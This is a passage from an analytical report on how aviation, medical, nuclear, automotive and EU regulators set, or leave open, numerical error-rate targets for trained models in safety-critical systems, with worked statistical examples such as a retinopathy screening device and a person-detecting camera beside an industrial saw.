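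For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It invited comments from July 2026 to July 2027 on possible chapters, including safety management, safety cases and validation methods. A company can ignore the guidance without breaking any rule, although a court or state regulator might ask why it did so. States can set their own conditions for operating on their roads. California, for example, requires permits.

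The federal government has stronger powers after a vehicle is in use. It can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, and it requires companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA has asked to renew the reporting scheme for three years in a simpler form focused on the information most important for safety. Regulators can use the reports to spot a dangerous pattern, but they can't calculate a crash rate from them because the reports don't include mileage. American manufacturers can therefore put a driverless car on sale without telling any federal official what crash rate they consider acceptable.

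## How regulators set targets in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

Aircraft manufacturers, medical device companies and nuclear operators generally need a regulator's permission before putting a new safety-related system into use, so they cannot keep their failure rates private as American carmakers can. Aviation authorities publish a maximum failure rate for each level of failure severity and let the manufacturer divide it among components. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, agrees a target figure with the company for each new kind of product. British nuclear inspectors limit how much reliability an operator may claim for a computer, even when test results would support a stronger claim.

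### Aviation: the severity fixes the limit

An aircraft manufacturer lists what would happen if each function failed and proposes a severity for each failure. The authority reviews the list and can disagree. Once they settle the severity, the published scale gives the limit, and the manufacturer divides it among the components. The authority then checks the calculations, the test results and the development records.

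The severity grade leaves the most room for argument, because a change of one grade changes the limit by a factor of 100. In the warning system for taxiing aircraft, for example, the detector is allowed to overlook one no-entry sign in 5,000. If the authority decided that tired pilots would come to rely on the warning, and reclassified its loss from minor to major, the detector could overlook only one sign in 500,000. Showing at 95% confidence that it met this limit would take about 1.5 million approaches without a failure, up from about 15,000.

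The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has kept this scale for machine learning and added requirements for how developers build and test a model. Its main guidance so far is a concept paper, which EASA describes as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The second issue, from March 2024, covers models that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA expects the applicant to choose metrics for the model's performance and reliability, and to set the values, which EASA does not supply, for checking in service whether the design assumptions still hold.

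The objectives also require "quantifiable generalization bounds", as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports, and evidence that the model is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain. A generalisation bound is a guarantee, at a stated confidence, about how far a model's error rate in use can differ from its error rate on the data its developers had. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. With 10,000 independent test images drawn from actual use and 95% confidence, the two rates differ by at most

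√(ln(2 / 0.05) ÷ (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.014.

A sign detector that made no mistakes in this test could therefore still miss up to 1.4% of signs, about 70 times its limit of 0.02%. The zero-failure rule gives a tighter bound of 0.03% from the same test because it uses the fact that nothing failed, but even that is slightly above the limit. An applicant could thus provide a valid bound that doesn't help show that the component meets its target. Bounds calculated from the training data alone are usually looser still, and for large networks they often exceed 100%.

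Developers can sometimes prove a property of a model instead of estimating an error rate. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Such a proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester would have tried. But developers must first state the property mathematically. They can use distances and angles to express "if another aircraft is close and straight ahead, advise a turn", but nobody has a formula for all the camera images that show a no-entry sign.

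In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions an authority might ask an applicant, including how the applicant verifies that the model performs its function at an "appropriate level of performance". The appropriate level depends on the safety assessment, and the evidence must be clearly linked to that assessment. EASA also wants the effort to reflect how far people rely on the output. A software tool may need no qualification of its own if staff fully and independently check everything it produces, but it does need qualification if they use its output in safety work without checking. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, so an applicant who relies on pilots to catch errors must show that they realistically can.

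### From guidance to rules

EASA first gave the concept paper legal effect through a special condition, an extra requirement it can impose when existing rules don't cover a new technology. A company had proposed to put a neural network in an aircraft system, and the rules for small aeroplanes didn't adequately address ethics or how to explain a model's behaviour. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) therefore requires applicants to show that they meet each applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. The three-page document specifies no error rate.

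EASA is now writing general rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, start from the second issue of the concept paper and divide the work into a generic framework and later adaptations for each part of aviation, including aircraft design, air traffic control, drones and pilot licensing. EASA proposed the generic framework in NPA 2025-07, which also responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped draft the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and Amazon.

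A generic framework can require applicants to define a metric, justify a threshold and test against it, but a single error rate would hardly suit both a cockpit warning and a program that predicts how fast aircraft will climb. Numerical targets for particular functions would fit better in the second proposal, which will adapt the framework to individual domains, although EASA has not promised any.

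EASA took comments on NPA 2025-07 from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. In June, before the rules were final, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and operations in which no person may be present. Applicants in those areas have even less precedent for choosing a reliability figure.

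### The industry standard

Aviation authorities usually leave the details to industry standards, which they accept as a way to comply. For machine learning, the US-based standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides presented to the FAA, describes a draft that covers only models that are trained on labelled examples before release and do not keep learning in service.

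The draft also excludes the most critical uses. Developers may not apply it to a component that needs a development assurance level above C. Level C normally goes with major failure conditions, for which the limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A developer can support that figure with about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is demanding but possible if the component can process recorded flights on many computers at once. The committee says it imposed the restriction out of caution about a new technology, but the restriction also keeps the standard roughly within the range that tests can reach.

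A model at level C can still be used in a more critical function. In aviation, engineers may assign a component a lower level than the function it serves if an independent component, developed to a higher level, also prevents the failure. For example, a trained model could detect obstacles on a runway while a conventional radar system at level A did the same job. The aircraft's safety would then depend mostly on the radar.

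The committee requires performance targets but wants engineers to set them for the system. Its view of errors in the model is less clear. Its slides say that a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", which suggests that no error rate is acceptable. The next lines, however, equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and "error acceptance". The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its performance requirement. A detector that misses one sign in 6,000 would then be correct if the limit were one in 5,000. On that reading, the committee still accepts a numerical limit on errors but avoids calling it a "failure rate", a phrase that Pai reported had divided its members.

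In a joint report, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean concluded that for machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic", which helps to explain why the committee needs the number. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes this remark but goes further, treating neural networks as if they might give different answers to the same input. A finished model of the kind this standard covers normally gives the same answer each time.

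Progress has been slow. A first ballot within SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee at that point aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked use cases and other supporting documents to follow by the end of June 2027. The use cases may matter more than the standard itself to a developer choosing a target, because they are the most likely to include examples of figures that a committee considers reasonable.

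### Medicine: a figure for each product

Medical device companies have no published scale to start from. A company with a new kind of device proposes how to measure its performance and what result would count as success, usually in meetings with the FDA before the trial. The FDA's reviewers can ask for different measures or stricter values. The company then runs the trial with the figures fixed in advance, and the FDA decides whether the results, the software documentation and the instructions for users justify marketing the device. A fixed value that a device has to beat without a direct comparison group is called a performance goal.

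In April 2018, the FDA authorised an autonomous AI system for diagnosis for the first time. The system, IDx-DR, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. An assistant in a family doctor's practice photographs both eyes. Without a doctor checking the pictures first, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

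The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin made the reference diagnoses, using more extensive photographs and scans than the software received. Of those enrolled, 819 had both a reference diagnosis and a result from the software. The investigators published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They had recruited extra patients likely to have the disease to get enough cases, so they also reported figures that correct for this.

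| Measure | Fixed before the trial | Observed | Corrected for recruitment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The sensitivity goal was higher than the specificity goal because the investigators regarded sensitivity as the measure of safety. A patient whose disease the software misses may go another year without treatment. Specificity matters because false alarms take up specialists' time with healthy people. For comparison, the investigators cited earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Many patients had no such examination, and the FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year.

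These comparisons make 85% a defensible goal, but they don't explain why it wasn't 80% or 90%. A goal set only to exceed the ophthalmologists' results in those studies could have been as low as 75%. Basing the goal on the harm from missed cases would have required an estimate of how many patients lose sight because of a year's delay. The figure seems to have been a judgement about what would be clearly useful and still achievable.

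The software also met the sensitivity goal only narrowly. Five more missed cases would have put its observed sensitivity below 85%, and the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. If the FDA had required the whole interval to be above 85%, the software would have needed to find about 179 of the 198 cases, or 90%. When only the observed figure has to meet the goal, a device with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% passes about half the time, and one at 83% passes about one time in five. For specificity, the whole interval is above the goal.

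Both figures leave out 33 patients with a reference diagnosis whose photographs the software could not use. Leaving them out is safe as long as someone refers those patients to a specialist. A practice with an untrained photographer might have many more such patients, so the trial separately measured the share of usable results, which was 96.1%.

### How one product's figure binds the next

IDx-DR had no approved predecessor, so the FDA authorised it by creating a new category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with special controls that every later device in the category must meet. A company must report the device's sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, each with a confidence interval. It must test the device under the conditions in which people will use it, and measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. If it uses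 several images from one patient, it may not assume that they are independent without good reason. The same assumption caused problems in the airport sign calculation.

The requirement to report the shares of correct results is useful because these shares depend on how common the disease is. In the trial, 24% of patients had the disease and 73% of referrals were correct. In a practice where 10% have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 48% of referrals correct. A doctor there who expected 73% might lose confidence in the software even though it was working as authorised.

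The values 85% and 82.5% influence later products indirectly, although the special controls do not contain them. A company that wants to sell a similar device must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which includes being as safe and effective. Reviewers therefore compare the new device's results with those of the earlier one, and a company planning a trial has good reason to adopt goals that the FDA has accepted before.

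Equivalence doesn't mean that every number has to be as good. EyeArt, a competing system that the FDA cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 85.0% in its published trial. Suppose both systems examined 1,000 people, of whom 100 had the disease. Using the corrected figures for IDx-DR, the results would be:

| | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 13 | 84 |
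| EyeArt | 4 or 5 | 135 |

EyeArt would find about eight more cases but raise about 51 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed case is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and most people would probably agree that it is. The comparison is rough because the two trials had different patients, but reviewers who judge equivalence have to make this kind of trade-off.

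Comparing each new device only with the previous one can also lower the standard gradually. If each device can be three percentage points less sensitive than the last because a small trial cannot detect the difference, the fifth successor could be 15 points less sensitive than the original. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing every device with the original goal as well as the most recent product, which is easier when the original goal is public, as it is here.

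### What the FDA asks of AI devices now

Under the FDA's more recent guidance, the target still depends on the product. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software recommends that companies describe the test protocol, state the acceptance criteria, and report results with confidence intervals, including results for relevant groups of patients. It does not set a general sensitivity target for each disease. The company proposes criteria that suit the device's purpose, and FDA reviewers decide whether those criteria are strict enough.

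Acceptance criteria have become more important because companies can now get changes approved in advance. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company may submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test them. The company can release a retrained version without a new application if it meets the criteria in the plan, and should not release it under the plan otherwise.

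This removes a delay that would discourage companies from fixing known weaknesses. But a single criterion replaces many separate reviews, and repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. Suppose a company tests each retrained model on 198 new patients with the disease and requires an observed sensitivity of at least 85%. If five successive versions all have a true sensitivity of 83%, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. Reusing the same patients would make the results less independent, but the developers might gradually fit the model to them. A reviewer can reduce both risks by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the criterion and by limiting how often the company may reuse a test set.

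### Nuclear power: a cap on the claim

A British nuclear operator proposes its own design and submits a safety case to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which decides whether to permit it. ONR's inspectors judge the case against published safety assessment principles, which include numerical targets for the whole site. For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, the basic safety level, which a site should not exceed, is 10⁻⁵ per year, and the objective is 10⁻⁷ per year. The operator has to show how its protection systems together achieve a tolerable frequency.

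This resembles aviation except in how much each system may contribute. Nuclear regulators from several countries, including Britain, agreed in a common position on safety-critical software to treat any claim below 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for a single software-based system with extreme caution. ONR's principles also set a more general limit for failures with a common cause, which can defeat all the duplicates in a system at once. An operator should generally not claim better than one such failure in 100,000 demands, even for a simple system. The limit can be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 for a complex or new system.

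Suppose that pressure in a reactor rises out of control once in ten years and that the resulting accident is allowed at most once in 10 million years. By the same division as for the shutdown valve, the protection can be allowed to fail at most once in a million demands. A computer-based system credited with failing once in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴) cannot meet this target alone. The operator has to add a second system, preferably hard-wired, that works on a different principle and fails at most once in 100 demands. ONR wants the two systems to share as little as possible, including sensors, power supplies and maintenance staff, to keep them independent.

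### Why test results don't lift the cap

On a fast test bench, a tester may run 3 million demands without a failure, which would support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand. The argument for capping such claims is that this calculation leaves out the chance of a flaw in the simulator or in the program that checks the answers.

Let q be the probability that the argument for the system's reliability has a serious flaw, p the failure probability if it is sound, and r the failure probability if it is not. Then

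P(failure) = (1 − q) × p + q × r.

If q and r are both 1%, the second term is 10⁻⁴, and the overall figure cannot be lower than that even if p is zero. To reach 10⁻⁶ with the same r, the operator would have to be 99.99% sure that the argument contained no serious flaw, and very few engineering arguments justify that much confidence. More tests on the same bench reduce p but not q.

The weakness of a cap is that this calculation does not determine the round number. Different values of q and r would give 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, and nobody can measure q or r well. A cap also gives operators little reason to improve a system beyond it, since the extra reliability earns no credit, and it forces them to pay for a second system that may be unnecessary. ONR can reply that a reactor's owner can afford the second system, and that a mistaken claim of 10⁻⁶ might go unnoticed for decades, because a protection system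 that acts once in ten years produces almost no service record.

### Applying the cap to a trained model

The same reasoning applies to a trained model, which is part of a computer-based system and is also complex and new. An operator should therefore expect credit for no better than 10⁻³, rather than 10⁻⁴, at least for the first installations.

ONR has examined whether its principles work for machine learning models. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise the regulator, concludes that the principles are strong, but that inspectors and operators will need further guidance to apply them meaningfully. Most of the uses it discusses are outside the reactor's main protection. They include vehicles that clean up decommissioned sites, software that alerts operators when safety systems may be under stress, and automation of simple operating tasks.

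For conventional software, ONR looks for two kinds of support, or "legs". The first is production excellence, meaning that the supplier followed demanding standards throughout development. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people separate from the supplier examine and test the finished product. The statistical testing of the Sizewell B protection software is an example of the second.

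Both are harder to establish for trained models. Inspectors have few mature standards for judging production excellence, and ONR's advisers note that people often cannot follow how a model reaches a decision. Independent testers can still measure how often the model is wrong. But the report illustrates how a model can pass thorough tests and still have defects between the test cases, because a small change to an input can change the model's answer. Its appendices discuss conservative Bayesian inference as a way to strengthen a reliability claim, and monitors that supervise the model as part of several layers of protection.

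The report generally assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service. A model that kept learning could adapt to new surroundings, but it could also become unsafe after inspection. The aviation committee excluded such models for much the same reason.

The cap will make no practical difference for many current models. If a camera system misses 1% of obstacles, its test results already rule out a claim close to 10⁻³. The cap matters when a developer has run a very large number of simulated tests with excellent results, which is also when the operator is most tempted to leave out the other protection.

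### Consistency, speed and room for error

Aviation, medical and nuclear regulators can treat the same evidence very differently. Suppose a trained model handles 3 million simulated demands without a failure. An aircraft engineer could enter a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand in the fault tree if the authority accepted that the simulation was realistic. The FDA's reviewers would probably ask for results from real patients and compare them with the goal for that product. A British nuclear inspector would be unlikely to accept a claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, whatever the simulation showed.

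Aviation has the most consistent targets, since two manufacturers whose systems can cause the same harm face the same limit for the whole system. They may still allocate very different shares of that limit to their models or argue for different severities. In medicine, products of one kind end up with similar targets because companies copy what the FDA accepted before, but a target for a retinopathy product gives little guidance for a melanoma product. In nuclear power, the cap is the same for everyone, but the credit a model gets below it depends on how inspectors view its safety case.

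Agreeing figures product by product was the fastest way to get a new technology into use. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, before SAE and EUROCAE had formed their joint committee, which has still not published its standard. EASA acted before it had a complete set of rules, through a special condition that took effect in 2022. ONR can apply a cap quickly, even to a technology it does not yet understand well, because the cap depends on how far people trust arguments about software in general. However, the safety case for each plant may take years.

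Nuclear regulators leave the most room for error. If a model's true failure rate is ten times the claimed rate, the second protection system is still there to prevent an accident. The aviation committee's restriction to level C has a similar effect while engineers gain experience, although manufacturers will want it lifted once engineers have some. Medical regulators accept a much higher error rate and rely partly on repeated testing. A patient whose retinopathy the software misses this year should have another test next year. If the two results were independent, the chance of missing the disease would fall from 13% on one test to less than 2% over two. But if the software overlooks a particular kind of damage, it may well overlook it again until the disease has advanced enough to look different.

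## How the EU AI Act and machinery law leave the figure open

The EU's AI Act sets a single accuracy requirement for products as different as melanoma software and programs that sort job applications. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their use. The Act has no table like the one aviation authorities use to turn "appropriate" into a number, so in most cases the company that sells the system will choose the number. A camera that detects people near a dangerous machine is an exception, because machinery standards already limit how often such a safety function may fail. That limit is far stricter than anything developers of vision models normally test for.

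### What Article 15 requires

The Act uses "accuracy" to mean more than the share of correct answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission, when it requested standards, explained accuracy as how well a system performs the task it was designed for, which is different from statistical accuracy. A maker of melanoma software could therefore rely on sensitivity and specificity rather than the share of correct answers.

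Article 9 adds a duty to manage risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, to an acceptable level. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, so it can't set the thresholds to match the results. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a reliability target, but Article 9 doesn't restrict which thresholds the provider sets. It also doesn't specify how to decide what risk is acceptable, such as by comparing the system with people or capping each person's risk.

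Annex IV requires the provider to name the metrics it chose in the technical documentation, justify them for the particular system, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for the relevant groups of people. The provider must also state the accuracy level in the instructions for use, so that a buyer such as a clinic or factory knows what to expect. The buyer must then follow the instructions and monitor how the system performs.

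Suppose a company sets a threshold of 80% sensitivity for its melanoma software, measures 83%, and documents everything. An inspector can check the 83% fairly easily, but to object to the 80%, the inspector must argue that missing one melanoma in five is unacceptable for this use. The Act offers some support for that argument, because a recital ties accuracy to the state of the art. The inspector has a strong case if competing products find 90% of melanomas, but much less evidence if the product is the first of its kind.

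### When the duties apply

None of this is enforceable yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
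| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The reasons given in the Omnibus are that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

Even after the new dates, Article 15 will apply directly to only some safety-related products, because Annex I has two sections. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 15 will apply directly to melanoma software. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, where the Act's requirements apply only through the rules for each industry. This is why EASA is writing AI rules for aviation. Even for Section A, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including Article 15, where a product law already protects people equally well. It must specify those cases by August 2027.

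If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that plans to sell melanoma software in late 2028 therefore has a reason to sell the first copy in July of that year. Companies and authorities may well disagree about whether retraining counts as a significant change.

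### Who fills in the number

EU product laws usually state the result a company must achieve and leave the technical details to standards, which the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the company complies with the corresponding part of the law. Companies can prove compliance without following the standard, and they stay responsible for meeting the law itself.

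This works well for an electrical plug or a lift cable because engineers broadly agree on what is safe and can put it in the standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the AI standards to describe how to choose and measure metrics but leave the threshold to the provider, as existing international standards on software testing mostly do.

The provider's choice of figure may then go unexamined until after the product is on sale. Providers assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses. Among these uses, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. For AI in products, the relevant product law determines who assesses compliance. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that manufacturers allowed by a product law to rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body may still do so if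 the product contains a high-risk AI system. If the harmonised standard contains no threshold, the manufacturer both chooses the figure and judges whether it is good enough.

National market surveillance authorities can challenge that judgement later. They can demand the documentation and order changes, and for a large company the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. That will make companies careful about their paperwork, but whether they also choose a stricter threshold depends on how confident an authority is that it could defend a different threshold in court.

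The Act contains one other possible source of figures. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone is developing them.

### The state of the drafts

CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline and an extended August 2025 one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

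Accuracy is among the subjects furthest behind. Until early 2026, prEN 18229-2 was the planned accuracy standard ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), and articles about the Act often cite it as such. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a project page from the Serbian standards institute, describes it as a document on accuracy and robustness, with high-level requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular uses. The committee has since split up that document, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency.

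Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4. The project page from the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives its starting date as 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for a separate draft on robustness, prEN 18229-5. The committee therefore had 16 months to finish both before the first high-risk rules apply. The part on logging had already gone out for public comment in May. DIN still lists part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract describes transparency.

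StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a project that supports European standards work, describes the accuracy draft as sector-neutral terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The draft can hardly contain an error rate, since it has to suit both a medical scanner and a program that marks exams. A separate draft, prEN 18281, covers evaluation methods for computer vision. If it makes companies count errors in the same way, buyers will at least be able to compare the error rates of two cameras.

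The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is the most relevant to how strict a threshold should be. It requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. The risk management standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, has the same requirement and deliberately does not specify an acceptable level of risk. CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18228 to their members for comment in May 2026.

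To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual final vote on the AI standards if the comment stage goes well, and to address members' comments in the second edition. They call the measure exceptional and temporary, and it is understandable given the missed deadlines. But a national committee that wants a draft to include minimum performance figures, for example, may have to wait for that edition.

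The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission how it will review the finished standards, whether it has the expertise to do so, and whether it would replace a deficient standard with its own "common specifications". These would also give a presumption of conformity, and they are probably the most direct way for the Commission to publish a figure for a particular use without changing the Act.

### A camera beside a saw

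*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a camera with a trained model that detects people near a machine. Suppose such a camera monitors the area around an industrial saw. People step into the danger zone ten times an hour, and each time the camera has to stop the blade before they reach it.

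Machine builders commonly work out the required safety level from the standard ISO 13849, which takes into account how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury would be severe and exposure is frequent, but people have a reasonable chance of avoiding it, the standard requires performance level d. The function may then fail dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is also the upper limit for SIL 2. Counting each missed person as one dangerous failure, the limit per person is

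10⁻⁶ per hour ÷ 10 demands per hour = 10⁻⁷ per demand.

The function may miss at most one person in ten million. A camera that found 99.9999% of people would miss ten times as many as allowed. One that found 99.9%, a good result in many published tests, would miss someone about every 100 hours.

The permitted miss rate depends heavily on how often people enter the zone. For a machine that runs around the clock, the same hourly limit gives these figures.

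| How often someone enters | People the function may miss |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 in 114 |
| Once a day | 1 in 42,000 |
| Ten times an hour | 1 in 10 million |

A camera that is good enough for a maintenance hatch may therefore be inadequate for a busy workshop, even if both functions need the same performance level. A supplier who advertises a camera as "suitable for level d" should also state the number of demands per hour.

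The camera's electronics, the computer and the stop circuit also use part of the allowance. If they account for 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the model has 6 × 10⁻⁷ left, or one missed person in about 17 million entries. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 50 million entries without a miss. One saw running continuously would need about 570 years. A thousand saws, each running 4,000 hours a year, would need 15 months, provided that somebody could reliably tell when the camera missed a person.

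Misses in one uncommon situation can exceed the limit for the whole function, as with low sun at the airport. If one person in 10,000 is crouching to pick something up, and the model misses one in 100 of these people, it misses one person in a million from this cause alone, which is ten times the limit.

Most people the camera misses will probably notice the blade and step back, and the assessment already takes this into account. If people could not avoid the hazard, ISO 13849 would require level e, and the limit would be ten times stricter.

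As with the melanoma software, the provider needs a separate limit on false alarms, which no safety level specifies, because workers are tempted to bypass a camera that keeps stopping the machine for no reason.

The saw has to meet an existing safety level, so a threshold of one miss in 1,000 could not be "appropriate" for it, however carefully the provider documented the choice. But machine builders normally rely on prescribed methods for software, not on a measured failure rate. The provider of the camera therefore has a strict figure to meet and no generally accepted way to show that a trained model meets it.

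### Which law covers the camera

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Like the AI Act, it states what a manufacturer must achieve and leaves failure rates to standards. Who has to check a product depends on its type.

Wolny and colleagues explain that safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" always need assessment by a notified body. They take this term to mean systems that keep learning in use, so a camera whose training has finished does not count. Devices that detect people are on a separate list and need this assessment only if no suitable harmonised standard exists or the manufacturer doesn't follow it. No such standard currently exists for trained cameras, so a notified body would have to assess the one beside the saw.

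The AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product law requires an independent assessment. On Wolny and colleagues' reading, a new harmonised standard for trained cameras would therefore remove them from the high-risk category and its duties. A recital in the Omnibus, written for products that remain directly under the Act, suggests instead that the system stays high-risk even though the manufacturer avoids the independent assessment. That reading seems more sensible, since publishing a standard does not make a camera less dangerous.

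The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so Article 15 will not apply directly to the saw's camera. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission does not have to include a figure, and if it copies the wording of Article 15, machinery law will also require an "appropriate level" without specifying one.

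Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They fear that the Commission will weaken the safeguards when it transfers them, and they want the Commission to act well before 2028.

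Their concern about the content is reasonable, because nobody has seen the new requirements. The loss of time is smaller than it sounds, because the Act's rules for machinery were not due to apply until August 2027, and the Omnibus also delayed the rules for other products until August 2028. In the meantime, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out, the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply. A manufacturer may also rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can explain a legal duty but cannot create one. There is also no finished standard for accuracy yet.

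They also warn against narrowing the definition of a "safety component". Under the Omnibus, a component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The provider states the intended purpose, and a recital excludes systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience. A forklift maker could therefore describe its camera as driver assistance and argue that no safety requirement applies. Wolny and colleagues note that companies already use some such systems as assistance functions. An authority could reply that drivers come to depend on the brake, so its failure does endanger people. If the maker won, the camera would have no legally required failure rate.

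### AI inside the safety function

Machine builders have little official guidance on putting a trained model inside a safety function. The main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

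TR 5469 puts AI technology into one of three classes according to how far engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. Those standards are enough for the first class. For the second, they are not, but engineers can identify other methods that give the necessary assurance. For the third, no such methods are known. The report also grades each use of AI by how much it influences safety. A model that triggers the stop itself has the most influence, one that only helps engineers design the stop function has less, and one that is properly separated from the function has none.

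A simple formula that a program has fitted to well-understood physics may belong in the easiest class. The neural network in the saw's camera belongs in the middle class at best, and it has the greatest possible influence on safety. TR 5469 compares the risks of these combinations of class and influence only qualitatively, so a developer can learn from it that the saw's combination is demanding, but not what miss rate it requires.

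For models that existing standards do not cover, the report divides the work into collecting data, learning from them, and producing outputs in use. For each stage, engineers choose the properties the system needs, find methods to achieve them, and derive acceptance criteria. For the camera, they might require enough images of people crouching or half hidden, check that small changes in lighting do not change the model's outputs, and confirm that the stop signal always arrives in time. ISO/IEC warn that repeated training on common cases can make a model fit rare but real ones less well, so a camera could improve its average score while getting worse at detecting crouching people.

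This is a useful way to organise the work, but, like AIST's levels, a list of good properties cannot replace a measured failure rate.

A successor, the TS 22440 series, is in preparation. As a set of technical specifications, it can contain requirements, but it will have less authority than a full international standard. BSI, the British standards body, reports that AI experts are writing it with functional safety experts from the committee responsible for IEC 61508. It covers properties, risk factors, methods and system architectures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain worked examples. Voting and comments on a committee draft of it closed in April 2026. An example with numbers could influence manufacturers considerably, because they would have something official to copy.

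### Leaving the stop to a laser scanner

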